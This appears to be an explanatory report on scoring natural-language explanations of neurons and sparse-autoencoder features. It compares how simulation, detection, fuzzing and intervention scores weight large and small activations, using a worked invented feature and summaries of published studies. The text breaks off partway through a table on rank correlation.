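# How scores for neuron and feature explanations weight large and small activations

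## Feature activations, explanations and the four ways of scoring them

Automated interpretability is a branch of AI research in which one language model describes, in ordinary words, what goes on inside another. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes many thousands of internal numbers for each token. To find out what one of these numbers tracks, researchers collect passages in which it is high and have a language model write a phrase to explain it, such as "legal terms" or "names of rivers". The phrase may be wrong, or right only some of the time, so they also need a score to separate good explanations from bad ones. The several scores in use do not always agree, partly because they give different weight to the few tokens where the number is very high, the many where it is slightly above zero, and the great majority where it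 is zero.

### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and zeros

The older target of such explanations is the neuron. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, contains a block of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. The simplest common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation on the current token, and the neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

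Most of the time, a neuron does not fire. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the non-zero values in T5-Base, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. About half the values were non-zero before training, as expected with random weights, but after training the average across layers was 2.7%. The training objective does not reward zeros, and the same pattern appeared in image models the team trained on random labels or random pictures, so the researchers suspect that it comes from the training process itself. Neurons also differ a good deal in activation frequency, the share of tokens on which they fire. In the first layer of a trained T5, a few neurons fired on around half of all tokens, while about 93.5% fired on fewer than one in ten.

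Those counts come from an older kind of model. As Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), recent models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, and their neurons seldom produce an exact zero, though many values are close to it. A neuron in such a model is therefore "silent" when its value is near enough to zero, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

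Neurons are also hard to describe for a second reason, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to get round this. It is a small network that turns the model's internal state on a token into a much longer list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the original state from that list. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that a large body of text touches on a huge number of concepts but any one sentence contains only a few, so a good list should have many entries, most of them zero each time. SAEs are designed to produce these zeros. One method adds a penalty during training that grows with the size of the entries, and another keeps only the largest few entries and sets the rest to zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*,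 worked with SAEs of 131,000 entries and more, of which fewer than 60 were non-zero at once.

Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, and its value on a token is its activation. Some features in early SAEs fired on Arabic text, for example, and others on citations in scientific papers. The difference between a neuron and an SAE feature hardly matters for scoring. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats both as "units", meaning any single number that a network computes from its input. This report uses "feature" for both.

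### From activations to an explanation

There are far too many features for people to label by hand. OpenAI published machine-written explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, which is a small model by present standards. Features are explained and tested in a three-step pipeline. In the usual terms, given in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a subject model has the features that need explaining, an explainer writes the explanations, and a third model tests them.

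The first step is to run the subject model over a large amount of ordinary text and record the activations. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Some features are very rare even in a sample this large. In one set of SAEs with 131,000 features each, about 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired.

Next, the explainer receives a selection of excerpts in which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues give it 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed underneath. In a worked example from their prompt, one excerpt has "over the moon" marked, with activations of 5, 6 and 9, and another has "till the cows come home" marked, with activations between 5 and 8. The example's answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". They ask for a short explanation, so the explainer has to compress the excerpts into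 a phrase or a sentence.

The explanation also depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. OpenAI's researchers took the 20 that activated the neuron most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a mix of up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the feature's non-zero range. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the strongest excerpts alone tend to be concise but too narrow, while those written from excerpts across the whole range are sometimes too broad to mean much.

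In the third step, a language model uses the explanation to make predictions about text, and the researchers compare those predictions with how the feature actually behaved. The text should be new, because an explanation can fit a coincidental pattern in the excerpts it was based on, and this shows up only on new text. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore want the text used for explaining kept fully apart from the text used for testing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for the two, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. It also has two models swap roles, so that each tests the descriptions the other wrote. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, instead mostly use the same model, Google's Gemini Flash, to write explanations and to score them.

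### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and intervention

The scores differ in what they require of the model in the third step.

Simulation scoring is the most demanding of the four methods. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced it at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The model reads the explanation and a stretch of text, then predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 when they have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

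In detection, the model sees the explanation and several whole excerpts, and is asked to pick out the excerpts in which the feature fires. It doesn't have to predict how strongly the feature fires or on which tokens. Detection comes from the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

Fuzzing goes back to single tokens but keeps the yes-or-no answer. The model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marks are on the tokens where the feature fired in some excerpts and on other tokens in the rest. In detection, as Chen (2026) explains in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, the model gets unmarked text and has to decide whether any token in it fits.

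These methods all test whether an explanation matches the text that activates a feature. Intervention scoring instead tests whether it matches the feature's effect on the model's output. The experimenter changes the feature's value while the subject model is running, for example by increasing it as the model writes, and checks how well the explanation accounts for the resulting change in output. This makes the explanation a causal claim. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reads explanations this way, as claims that a neuron carries a given concept through to the model's behaviour.

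### Precision, recall and balanced accuracy

If an explanation consists of yes-or-no predictions, it can fail by predicting yes too often or too rarely. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example in which a neuron's inputs are pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so the right explanation is "pet".

Suppose the explanation on offer is "dog". It predicts two firings, and both occur. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occur, so here it is 1. Recall is the share of actual firings that were predicted, and since the cat is missing it is only 2/3. Now suppose the explanation is "animal". It predicts a firing on all six pictures, so recall is a perfect 1, but precision falls to 1/2 because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo are false alarms. Precision cannot tell "dog" from "pet", and recall cannot tell "animal"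 from "pet". (Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as the thing that predicts it.)

Balanced accuracy averages the share of firing items that the explanation gets right and the share of silent items that it gets right. "Dog" is right on 2/3 of the firing pictures and all the silent ones, which gives 0.83. "Animal" is right on all the firing pictures and none of the silent ones, which gives 0.5, the same as random guessing.

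The same two mistakes occur with language models. EleutherAI illustrates them with a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't", which gives it high precision but low recall.

### An invented feature and three explanations of it

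Real features are messy and nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so a made-up feature with fixed numbers is a useful example. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, this feature has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens, all of which are the word "hospital". It has an activation of 1 on another 900, which are other medical words such as "nurse", "dose" and "surgery", and zero on the remaining 99,000. The strong tokens are a tenth of the tokens on which the feature fires, but they account for 1,000 of the 1,900 units of activation, a little over half.

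The feature has three candidate explanations. PEAK, "the word hospital", matches the 100 tokens on which the feature fires strongly but misses the other 900 on which it fires. ALL, "medical words", matches all 1,000 of these tokens and no others. BROAD, something like "words about health and the body", matches the same 1,000 tokens and another 1,000 on which the feature doesn't fire.

| Explanation | Tokens predicted to fire | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
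|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAK | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| ALL | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BROAD | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.995 |

BROAD, in the last row, has the same precision and recall as "animal" in the picture example, but its balanced accuracy is almost perfect, while that of "animal" was 0.5. This is because the feature fires so rarely. BROAD's thousand false alarms are as many as the feature's real firings, but balanced accuracy measures them against the 99,000 silent tokens, of which they are only about 1%.

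The invented feature is simpler than a real one. It has two levels of activation, while a real feature has a continuous range, and its weak activations share an obvious theme, which a real feature's may not. It is also active on 1% of tokens, whereas Paulo and colleagues report that most of their SAE features were active in less than 0.1% of the data. Tokens where the feature is inactive are therefore even more dominant for a typical SAE feature. A yes-or-no reading of the explanation also leaves out activation strength. The phrase "medical words" gives no reason to expect ten times as much activation on "hospital" as on "nurse".

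ALL makes no mistakes about when the feature fires, but some scores may not rank it first. PEAK could score higher if the 100 strong tokens carry enough weight, and BROAD could tie with ALL if the test contains few of the silent tokens that BROAD gets wrong. The four scores can therefore be compared by which of the three explanations each ranks highest, and by how much.

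## What a feature's weak activations contain and whether they matter

PEAK, "the word hospital", is right about every strong activation of the invented feature and misses every weak one. Whether that makes it a good explanation depends on how one measures the share of the feature it covers.

### Three measures of how much an explanation covers

The simplest measure counts firings. PEAK covers 10% of the feature by this measure, which is the same as its recall. A second measure adds up the activations, so a token with an activation of 10 counts ten times as much as one with an activation of 1. A third squares each activation before adding, so the same token counts a hundred times as much.

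| Measure | "Hospital" | Other medical words | Share covered by PEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firings | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Summed activation | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 900 × 1 = 900 | 53% |
| Summed squared activation | 100 × 10² = 10,000 | 900 × 1² = 900 | 92% |

The explanation "medical words other than hospital" would cover the remaining 90% of the firings, 47% of the summed activation and 8% of the summed squares. ALL and BROAD cover 100% on every measure because both include every token on which the feature fires. BROAD's thousand false alarms don't change these percentages, since a token on which the feature doesn't fire adds zero to each total.

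The gap between the measures depends on how much larger the peaks are than the other activations. If the feature had an activation of 3 on "hospital" instead of 10, PEAK would still cover 10% of the firings, but only 25% of the summed activation and 50% of the summed squares. In practice, yes-or-no scores count firings, some researchers plot summed activation, and the Pearson correlation in simulation scoring uses squares.

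### What researchers have found below the peaks

The weak activations of real features are often less tidy than those of the invented one.

Much of the evidence comes from image networks, where labelled pictures show which concepts are present. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) divided a neuron's activations into eight equal bands between zero and its maximum and checked which classes of picture fell into each band. One neuron in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, responded to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dog-like animals lower down. An explanation based on the pictures with the highest activations misses the dogs. Another neuron responded to birds across its whole range, with different kinds of bird in different bands.

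A year earlier, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had tried to find out how common such mixtures are. Similar earlier methods matched concepts only to the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues sorted all the non-zero activations into five groups, from weakest to strongest, and for each group searched for the combination of up to three concepts that best matched the parts of the pictures where the neuron fired. The concepts matched to one neuron's groups included windmills, closets and amusement parks.

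The team then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% had unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas had put the share at 31% for the top range alone. Part of the increase comes from a stricter test, which a neuron passed only if the labels of all five groups were related, rather than if a single label was coherent. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that these judgements are subjective.

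Their results suggest that the weakest activations often have no theme. For 93% of neurons in a network with ReLU, the lowest group got a label such as "black or blue or grey", the kind of label the method also gives to an untrained network. The share fell to 37% in the second group and 1% in the third. In a network without ReLU, where activations can be negative, these labels were most common in the middle group, which held the values closest to zero.

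Language models show something similar, though the evidence is less direct. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons' values on texts with known topics, such as sports or business news. Each topic's values formed roughly a bell curve. In the neurons with the highest activations, the curves for different topics had different centres and overlapped little, while in other neurons they overlapped more. The "neurons" in this study are entries in a layer's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. These entries are seldom zero and can be negative, so values in the lower part of a neuron's range are not necessarily weak activations in the sense used for SAE features.

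Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, report that many SAE features are interpretable only when they fire strongly, although SAE features were supposed to be cleaner than neurons. Their example is a feature from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature fired on explanatory notes in Python code. In the bottom 30%, it also fired on a wide range of text unrelated to code.

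Strong activations can also mix several concepts. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) looked only at text that strongly activated a neuron, and had language models split each neuron's behaviour into separate concepts. They found about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in two smaller models.

A neuron's strongest activations can also seem to show different patterns in different collections of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, an older Google language model, in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the top sentences from novels had characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who saw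 only one of these lists would have had a convincing explanation. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

They explain this partly by geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's internal space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be alike. The sentences at the far end of a region will therefore often resemble each other, whatever the neuron tracks. Random directions in the space produced convincing patterns about as often as neurons did. The top ten sentences from one collection could also fall well down the activation range of another. When the team compared collections in pairs, the activations of the two top tens overlapped only 38% of the time. A neuron's apparent peak therefore depends partly on which text researchers search.

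### The case for weighting the peaks

An SAE rebuilds the model's internal state by adding contributions from its features. Each feature has a fixed direction, usually of length one, and the activation sets how far to move in that direction. An activation of 10 on "hospital" therefore moves the rebuilt state ten times as far as an activation of 1 on "nurse". If the rebuilt state were otherwise exact, leaving the feature out would cause a squared error of 100 on "hospital" and 1 on "nurse". The summed measure therefore reflects how far the feature moves the rebuilt state, and the squared measure reflects the squared error from leaving it out, which is the kind of error SAE training usually minimises.

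Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE study from Anthropic, that large activations are the most important to interpret correctly because they affect the model's predictions more. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) agree in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, and they tested how well an explanation fits both large and small activations. They trained SAEs on attention layers, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One feature, in a two-layer model, fires on a token that came just before "board" earlier in the text. If a passage contains "blackboard" and later the token "black", the feature fires on the second "black".

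The researchers wrote a simple program to find every case of this pattern and compared its output with the feature's firings. Strong activations nearly always matched the pattern, but many weak ones did not. When they weighted each firing by its activation, which is the summed measure, most of the total came from genuine cases. They also removed the feature and measured how much the model's next-token predictions worsened. Of the increase in error, 82% came from places where the next token was "board", so the explanation still accounted for most of what the feature did.

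Kissane and colleagues think the weak false positives have mundane causes. Some of those in the middle of the range were near misses, looser versions of the pattern that the program was too crude to catch. The SAE may have caused others. It had about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so a concept without its own feature could show up as small activations of several others. The model may also store more concepts than it has perpendicular directions, in which case each concept interferes slightly with the rest. A better-worded explanation could cover the near misses but do little about the interference.

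This is good evidence about one feature. A second feature, for questions that begin with "Which", also matched its explanation well at high activations and less well at low ones. Both come from the same very small model, and the researchers chose them for close study, so they may match their explanations better than most features do.

### The case for counting weak activations

Many weak activations together can matter as much as a few strong ones. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each picture. They then ranked the pictures by how strongly each one activated the neuron.

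| Pictures, ranked by activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Both sides can use these numbers. A picture in the top 0.2% had more than seven times the average effect, which supports the argument for peaks. But an explanation that covered only the top tenth of pictures would leave out 69% of the neuron's effect. The top tenth also accounted for more of the effect in the network's last block (39%) than in its first layer (12%).

 

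The bottom half of the pictures still accounted for 23% of the effect, so these image neurons must have been active on many of those pictures. An SAE feature's whole effect must come from the few tokens on which it fires, because setting its activation to zero changes nothing where it is already zero.

La Rosa and colleagues ran a related test on their five groups, blanking out one range of activations at a time and counting how often the network's answer changed. Blanking the weakest group changed 9.7% of answers. Blanking any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, so the middle of the range mattered about as much as the top.

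Quirke and colleagues tried to eliminate weak activations by training transcoders in which every activation had to be either 0 or 1. The average feature got a better fuzzing score, but some features fired very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, with no pattern the researchers could identify. When they weighted features by how often they fired, the binary version was often slightly worse than the ordinary one. They suspect that information from the weak activations had moved into these very frequent features. If so, the weak activations had carried information the transcoder needed, even though nobody could describe it. However, in a single run on a larger model, the binary version stayed ahead after the weighting, so the result is not settled.

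Another, more practical objection to ignoring weak activations is that they make up most of a feature's firings. An explanation such as PEAK is therefore a poor guide to when a feature is active. Real explanations have this problem too. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from a feature's top examples become less accurate for weaker activations.

### How the purpose decides the weighting

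These arguments conflict only if an explanation has a single use. If the goal is to know what the model would lose without the feature, strong activations should count for more than weak ones, and the summed or squared measure is a reasonable approximation of the feature's effect. PEAK does fairly well by that standard. It does badly if the goal is to know when the feature is active, because every activation then counts equally.

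Even for the second use, which explanation is better depends on what counts as "active". Suppose an engineer uses the invented feature as an alarm that goes off at any activation above zero. ALL describes this alarm perfectly, and PEAK misses 90% of the times it goes off. If the engineer instead sets the threshold at 5, the alarm goes off only on "hospital", so PEAK describes it perfectly and ALL predicts 900 alarms that never happen.

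Weak activations matter when editing a model because changing them can have side effects. An engineer who switched off the "snow" neuron in ResNet-50 could also change how the network handles dogs. Haider and colleagues measured such side effects in GPT-2, using encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. Setting half the neurons in a layer to zero to erase one category cut accuracy on that category by 81 percentage points and on the others by 15. When they zeroed those neurons only while their values were in the target category's usual range, accuracy still fell by 78 points on the target but by just 1.5 on the others. The method worked less well in Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points, compared with 91 when the neurons were zeroed regardless of their values.

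An explanation can also give a strength for each concept, which removes some of the need to choose a weighting. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, and their description of the snow neuron begins with 2.78 for snowmobile, 2.60 for ski and 1.97 for sled. For the invented feature, "10 for hospital, 1 for any other medical word" would be exactly right at every activation level. Most explanations of language-model features are phrases without numbers, so whoever designs the score has to choose the weighting.

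## How simulation scoring weights each activation

Simulation scoring uses the Pearson correlation, so each token's weight in the score is roughly proportional to the square of its activation. PEAK therefore scores far higher than ALL on ordinary text, even though it misses nine out of ten firings.

### How the simulator makes its predictions

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as the simulator. They told it that a neuron looks for some particular thing in a short document, that activations run from 0 to 10, and that most of them are 0. The prompt then gave a few worked examples from other neurons, the explanation being tested, and the new text with one token per line. The word "unknown" followed each token in place of its activation.

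GPT-4 gives a probability to every possible next token, and the experimenters read off the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10 at each "unknown" instead of having it write a number. Chen, who ran the method with a smaller open model, rescales these eleven probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the numbers. If the model gives 70% to 0, 20% to 1 and 10% to 8, the prediction for that token is 1.0. A low prediction can therefore come from a high probability on a low number or from probability spread across low and high numbers.

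The method works only with models for which these probabilities are available. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator because they were not available for GPT-4.

A simulation usually covers several excerpts. OpenAI's code combines the tokens from all the excerpts into one list and calculates a single correlation, instead of calculating one for each excerpt and averaging them. One reason to combine them is that an excerpt in which the feature never fires has no correlation, because the formula would divide by zero.

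Pooling also affects the weighting. If the invented feature fires only on "nurse" in one excerpt and only on "hospital" in another, ALL predicts a firing on the right word and nowhere else, so its correlation within each excerpt is 1. Averaging the correlations over such excerpts would give ALL a perfect score. Pooling puts "nurse" and "hospital" on the same scale, so predicting the same activation for both counts as an error.

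### The Pearson formula and its weights

Let a be a token's true activation and p the simulator's prediction, and let ā and p̄ be their averages over all the pooled tokens. The simulation score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

where Σ means a sum over tokens. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the OpenAI team used this correlation as a cheaper stand-in for a test on the subject model's output.

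Linear rescaling leaves the score unchanged. If every prediction doubles, p − p̄ doubles too, and the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. If every prediction rises by 3, so does the average, so p − p̄ stays the same. The simulator can therefore use a scale from 0 to 10 even if the real activations go up to 0.5 or 40. OpenAI's method includes a calibration step that converts predictions to the neuron's own scale, but Chen points out that this step cannot change the score as long as the fitted line slopes upwards. Other transformations do change it. In Chen's example, true activations of 0, 1 and 2 and predictions of 0, 1 and 4 have a correlation of 0.96, even though the predictions are in the right order.

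The formula also determines how much each token counts. If the predictions are exactly right, each token adds the squared distance of its activation from the mean, (a − ā)², to the numerator. The invented feature has a mean activation of 0.019 over the 100,000 tokens, so the squared distances are as follows.

| Tokens | Activation | Squared distance, each | Squared distance, all | Share of total |
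|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × "hospital" | 10 | 99.6 | 9,962 | 91.7% |
| 900 other medical words | 1 | 0.96 | 866 | 8.0% |
| 99,000 silent tokens | 0 | 0.0004 | 36 | 0.3% |

One occurrence of "hospital" counts as much as 104 of the weaker medical words, or about 276,000 tokens where the feature doesn't fire. For a feature that rarely fires, the mean activation is so close to zero that these shares nearly equal the shares of summed squared activation.

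Predictions on silent tokens can still lower the score. Wrongly predicting activation on a silent token barely changes the numerator, because a − ā is only −0.019 there, but it increases Σ(p − p̄)² in the denominator.

### Why PEAK beats ALL

Suppose the simulator predicts 1 for every token that fits an explanation and 0 for the rest. The table gives the resulting correlations over all 100,000 tokens for these explanations and two others.

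| Explanation | Tokens predicted to fire | Share of firings found | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAK | 100 | 10% | 0.96 |
| ALL | 1,000 | 100% | 0.57 |
| BROAD | 2,000 | 100% | 0.40 |
| "Medical words other than hospital" | 900 | 90% | 0.28 |
| "10 for hospital, 1 for any other medical word" | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

The last explanation scores 1 because the simulator can predict both strengths from it. ALL covers the same firings, but the simulator can predict only one strength for all of them. Since rescaling the predictions doesn't change the score, we can use the strength that fits best, which is the average activation of 1.9. It is too low by 8.1 on each "hospital" and too high by 0.9 on each of the other words. The squared errors add up to 7,290, of which "hospital" accounts for 6,561.

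With its one number set to 10, PEAK is exactly right on "hospital". It misses the 900 weaker words, which are 90% of the firings, but it is wrong by only 1 on each, so its squared errors add up to 900. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the prediction accounts for, is 92% for PEAK, 33% for ALL and 16% for BROAD.

A more complete explanation can therefore get a lower score. Suppose that 100 of the 900 weaker tokens are "nurse". The explanation "the word hospital or the word nurse" makes 100 more correct predictions than PEAK and no false ones, but its correlation is 0.74, compared with 0.96 for PEAK. Adding 100 tokens with zero activation to PEAK instead would give 0.68, which is not much worse. As a rule of thumb for rare features, adding a few tokens to a yes-or-no prediction raises the correlation only if their activations are more than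 half the average of the tokens already included. For PEAK that threshold is 5, and "nurse" has an activation of 1.

Whether ALL or PEAK scores higher depends on how much larger the peak activations are than the rest. If the activation on "hospital" were 3 instead of 10, ALL would score 0.89 and PEAK 0.71. The two would tie at an activation a little above 4.

A real simulator might also do better with ALL than the literal reading allows, because it could treat "hospital" as a more typical medical word than "dose" and give it a higher number. If it predicted twice as much for "hospital" as for the other words, ALL's correlation would rise to 0.77, still well below PEAK's. The improvement would come from the simulator's own weighting of the words.

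In Chen's data, a prediction that finds only the peaks correlates well with the activations of real SAE features. The data come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their explanations, and consist mainly of 17-token excerpts cut so that the strongest activation is in the middle. Chen tried a rule that uses no explanation and predicts a firing on the middle token of every excerpt and nowhere else. Its average correlation over 500 features was 0.73. In a smaller set of 50 features, the middle token held 68% of the total activation on average. Excerpts cut around peaks contain many more strong activations than ordinary text does, so the 0.73 is weak evidence about scores on the full activation distribution.

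Lee and colleagues varied the explainer's prompt, and their results are compatible with the squared weighting. One of their prompts lists only the tokens in the top tenth of activations, without the values, while OpenAI's original prompt gives the activation of every token. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the shorter prompt averaged a simulation score of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the original. With GPT-4, both averaged 0.17. Leaving out the weaker activations did not lower the score, though Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did better with the shorter prompt because it had trouble with complicated ones.

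### The ceiling for a perfect yes-or-no prediction

ALL scores 0.57, the highest possible score with these activations for a prediction that is 1 wherever the feature fires and 0 everywhere else. A short calculation gives this maximum for any feature.

Let g be the activation frequency, m the average of the non-zero activations and s their standard deviation. The ratio k = s/m measures their spread relative to the average, and it is 0 if the feature always fires at the same strength. Over all tokens, the activations have a mean of gm and a mean square of g(m² + s²) = gm²(1 + k²), so their variance is gm²(1 − g + k²). The yes-or-no prediction has a mean of g and a variance of g(1 − g). The covariance, which is the average of a × p minus the product of the two means, is gm − g²m = g(1 − g)m.

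The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

r = √[(1 − g) / (1 − g + k²)]

Chen proves the same formula for the middle-token rule when all the other tokens are silent. For the invented feature, g is 0.01, m is 1.9 and s is 2.7, so k is about 1.42 and the ceiling is 0.57, as in the table above. The next table gives the ceiling for other values of k, with the activation frequency kept at 1%.

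| k | Ceiling | Share of variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1.42 (the invented feature) | 0.57 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.31 | 10% |

If a feature's non-zero activations were spread evenly between zero and a maximum, k would be 0.58 and the ceiling about 0.86. If they followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and few large ones, k would be 1.

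The formula can be used to check a claim by Paulo and colleagues that simulation scoring depends mostly on finding the tokens with non-zero activations, because SAE features fire so rarely. They think a predictor could capture most of a feature's variance by giving the average non-zero activation when it expects the feature to fire and zero otherwise. This is one of their reasons for preferring yes-or-no scores.

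Rarity has almost no influence on the ceiling, which depends almost entirely on k. With k at 1.42, cutting the activation frequency from 1% to 0.01% raises the ceiling only from 0.574 to 0.576. The claim holds for features that fire at similar strengths each time, since a perfect yes-or-no prediction captures more than half the variance when k is below about 1. It fails when the activations are more spread out. The invented feature fires on only 1% of tokens, yet finding all of its firings captures a third of the variance, and finding a tenth of them captures 92%.

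In OpenAI's summary of the neuron study, a score of at least 0.8 is a sign that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Bills and colleagues were careful to specify top activations. Because of the ceiling, an explanation that identifies every firing but not its strength can reach 0.8 only if k is 0.75 or less.

Most neuron explanations score so low that the ceiling isn't their main problem. In Lee and colleagues' tests, average scores for randomly chosen GPT-2 neurons were between 0.10 and 0.13. Even neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's run averaged less than 0.30.

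### False alarms on ordinary text

EleutherAI also criticizes simulation scoring as biased towards recall. If the explanation of its "stop" feature is the over-broad "the word stop", a simulator could mark every "stop" and, according to EleutherAI, still get a high correlation.

On ordinary text, a broad explanation's score depends on how many of the tokens it marks are false alarms. If a rare feature always fires at the same strength, the correlation of a yes-or-no prediction is close to √(precision × recall), so precision matters as much as recall. The broad explanation scores about 0.95 if nine in ten occurrences of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't", but about 0.32 if only one in ten does. BROAD's thousand false alarms halve its precision and reduce its correlation from 0.57 to 0.40. The bias that EleutherAI describes appears when the test text leaves out most of the tokens where the feature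 doesn't fire, as top-and-random sampling does.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of whether a score distinguishes a correct explanation from one that is too narrow or too broad. Both start from labels marking which inputs fit the correct explanation. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels roughly doubles, to imitate one that is too broad.

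The score should go down in both cases. The researchers put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, count any drop of more than 0.001, and report the share of neurons with such a drop. A score passes the test if it drops for more than 90% of real neurons and more than 90% of simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

Pearson correlation on uniformly sampled inputs passes both tests. On average across several image models and two versions of GPT-2, the correlation dropped for 99.4% of real neurons when labels were missing and for 99.9% when there were extra labels. Recall never dropped in the extra-labels test, because extra labels cannot lower it. For the simulated neurons, the correlation fell from 1 to about 0.71 in both tests, and by about as much at an activation frequency of 0.01% as at 1%. This is encouraging for SAE features, which the team did not test directly.

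ALL's score drops on both tests, as it should. The extra-labels test turns ALL into an explanation like BROAD and lowers its score from 0.57 to 0.40. The missing-labels test, which deletes half of ALL's labels at random, also lowers the score to about 0.40. But random deletion removes labels for strong and weak activations in equal proportion. Deleting only the 900 labels for weak activations would turn ALL into PEAK and raise its score to 0.96. A scoring method can therefore pass the missing-labels test and still give a higher score to an explanation that leaves out nearly all of a feature's weak activations.

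The simulated neurons cannot reveal this problem because they are either on or off. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a more realistic version with an image model, replacing a broad category with its largest subcategory, and the correlation dropped for every neuron. But they chose the subcategory by size, whereas PEAK is a problem because it picks out the strongest activations.

In another experiment, the researchers used neurons whose correct explanation they already knew, such as output neurons that stand for one class of picture or one next token. They scored every neuron with every candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. Their summary measure is 1 if all the correct pairs score higher than all the incorrect ones, and close to 0 for random guessing. Pearson correlation did best, with 0.877, while F1, which combines precision and recall, got 0.814.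 The researchers think yes-or-no scores do somewhat worse because they discard information about activation strength. They also warn that output neurons may differ from those in the middle of a network.

Cosine similarity, which is the Pearson formula without subtracting the means, came second with 0.867. But when the researchers added 1 to every activation in one of their models, cosine similarity fell from the best result of any score to nearly zero, while the Pearson results stayed the same.

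### Rank correlation and the problem of ties

Because the squares give the peaks so much weight, one possible alternative is Spearman correlation, which ignores the size of activations and uses only their order. It replaces each value with its rank, from smallest to largest, and then calculates the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If the largest activation rises from 10 to 1,000, its rank stays the same.

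Ranking a sparse feature's activations is difficult because nearly all the tokens are tied at zero. The usual solution is to give tied tokens the average of the ranks they occupy. In the invented feature, the tokens at zero occupy ranks 1 to 99,000, so they all get 49,500.5. The weak firings get 99,450.5 and the strong ones 99,950.5, so "nurse" and "hospital" now have almost equal ranks, far above the tokens at zero. Giving tied tokens separate ranks in an arbitrary order instead makes a large difference.

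| Explanation | Pearson | Spearman, ties averaged | Spearman, ties in arbitrary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAK | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.003 |
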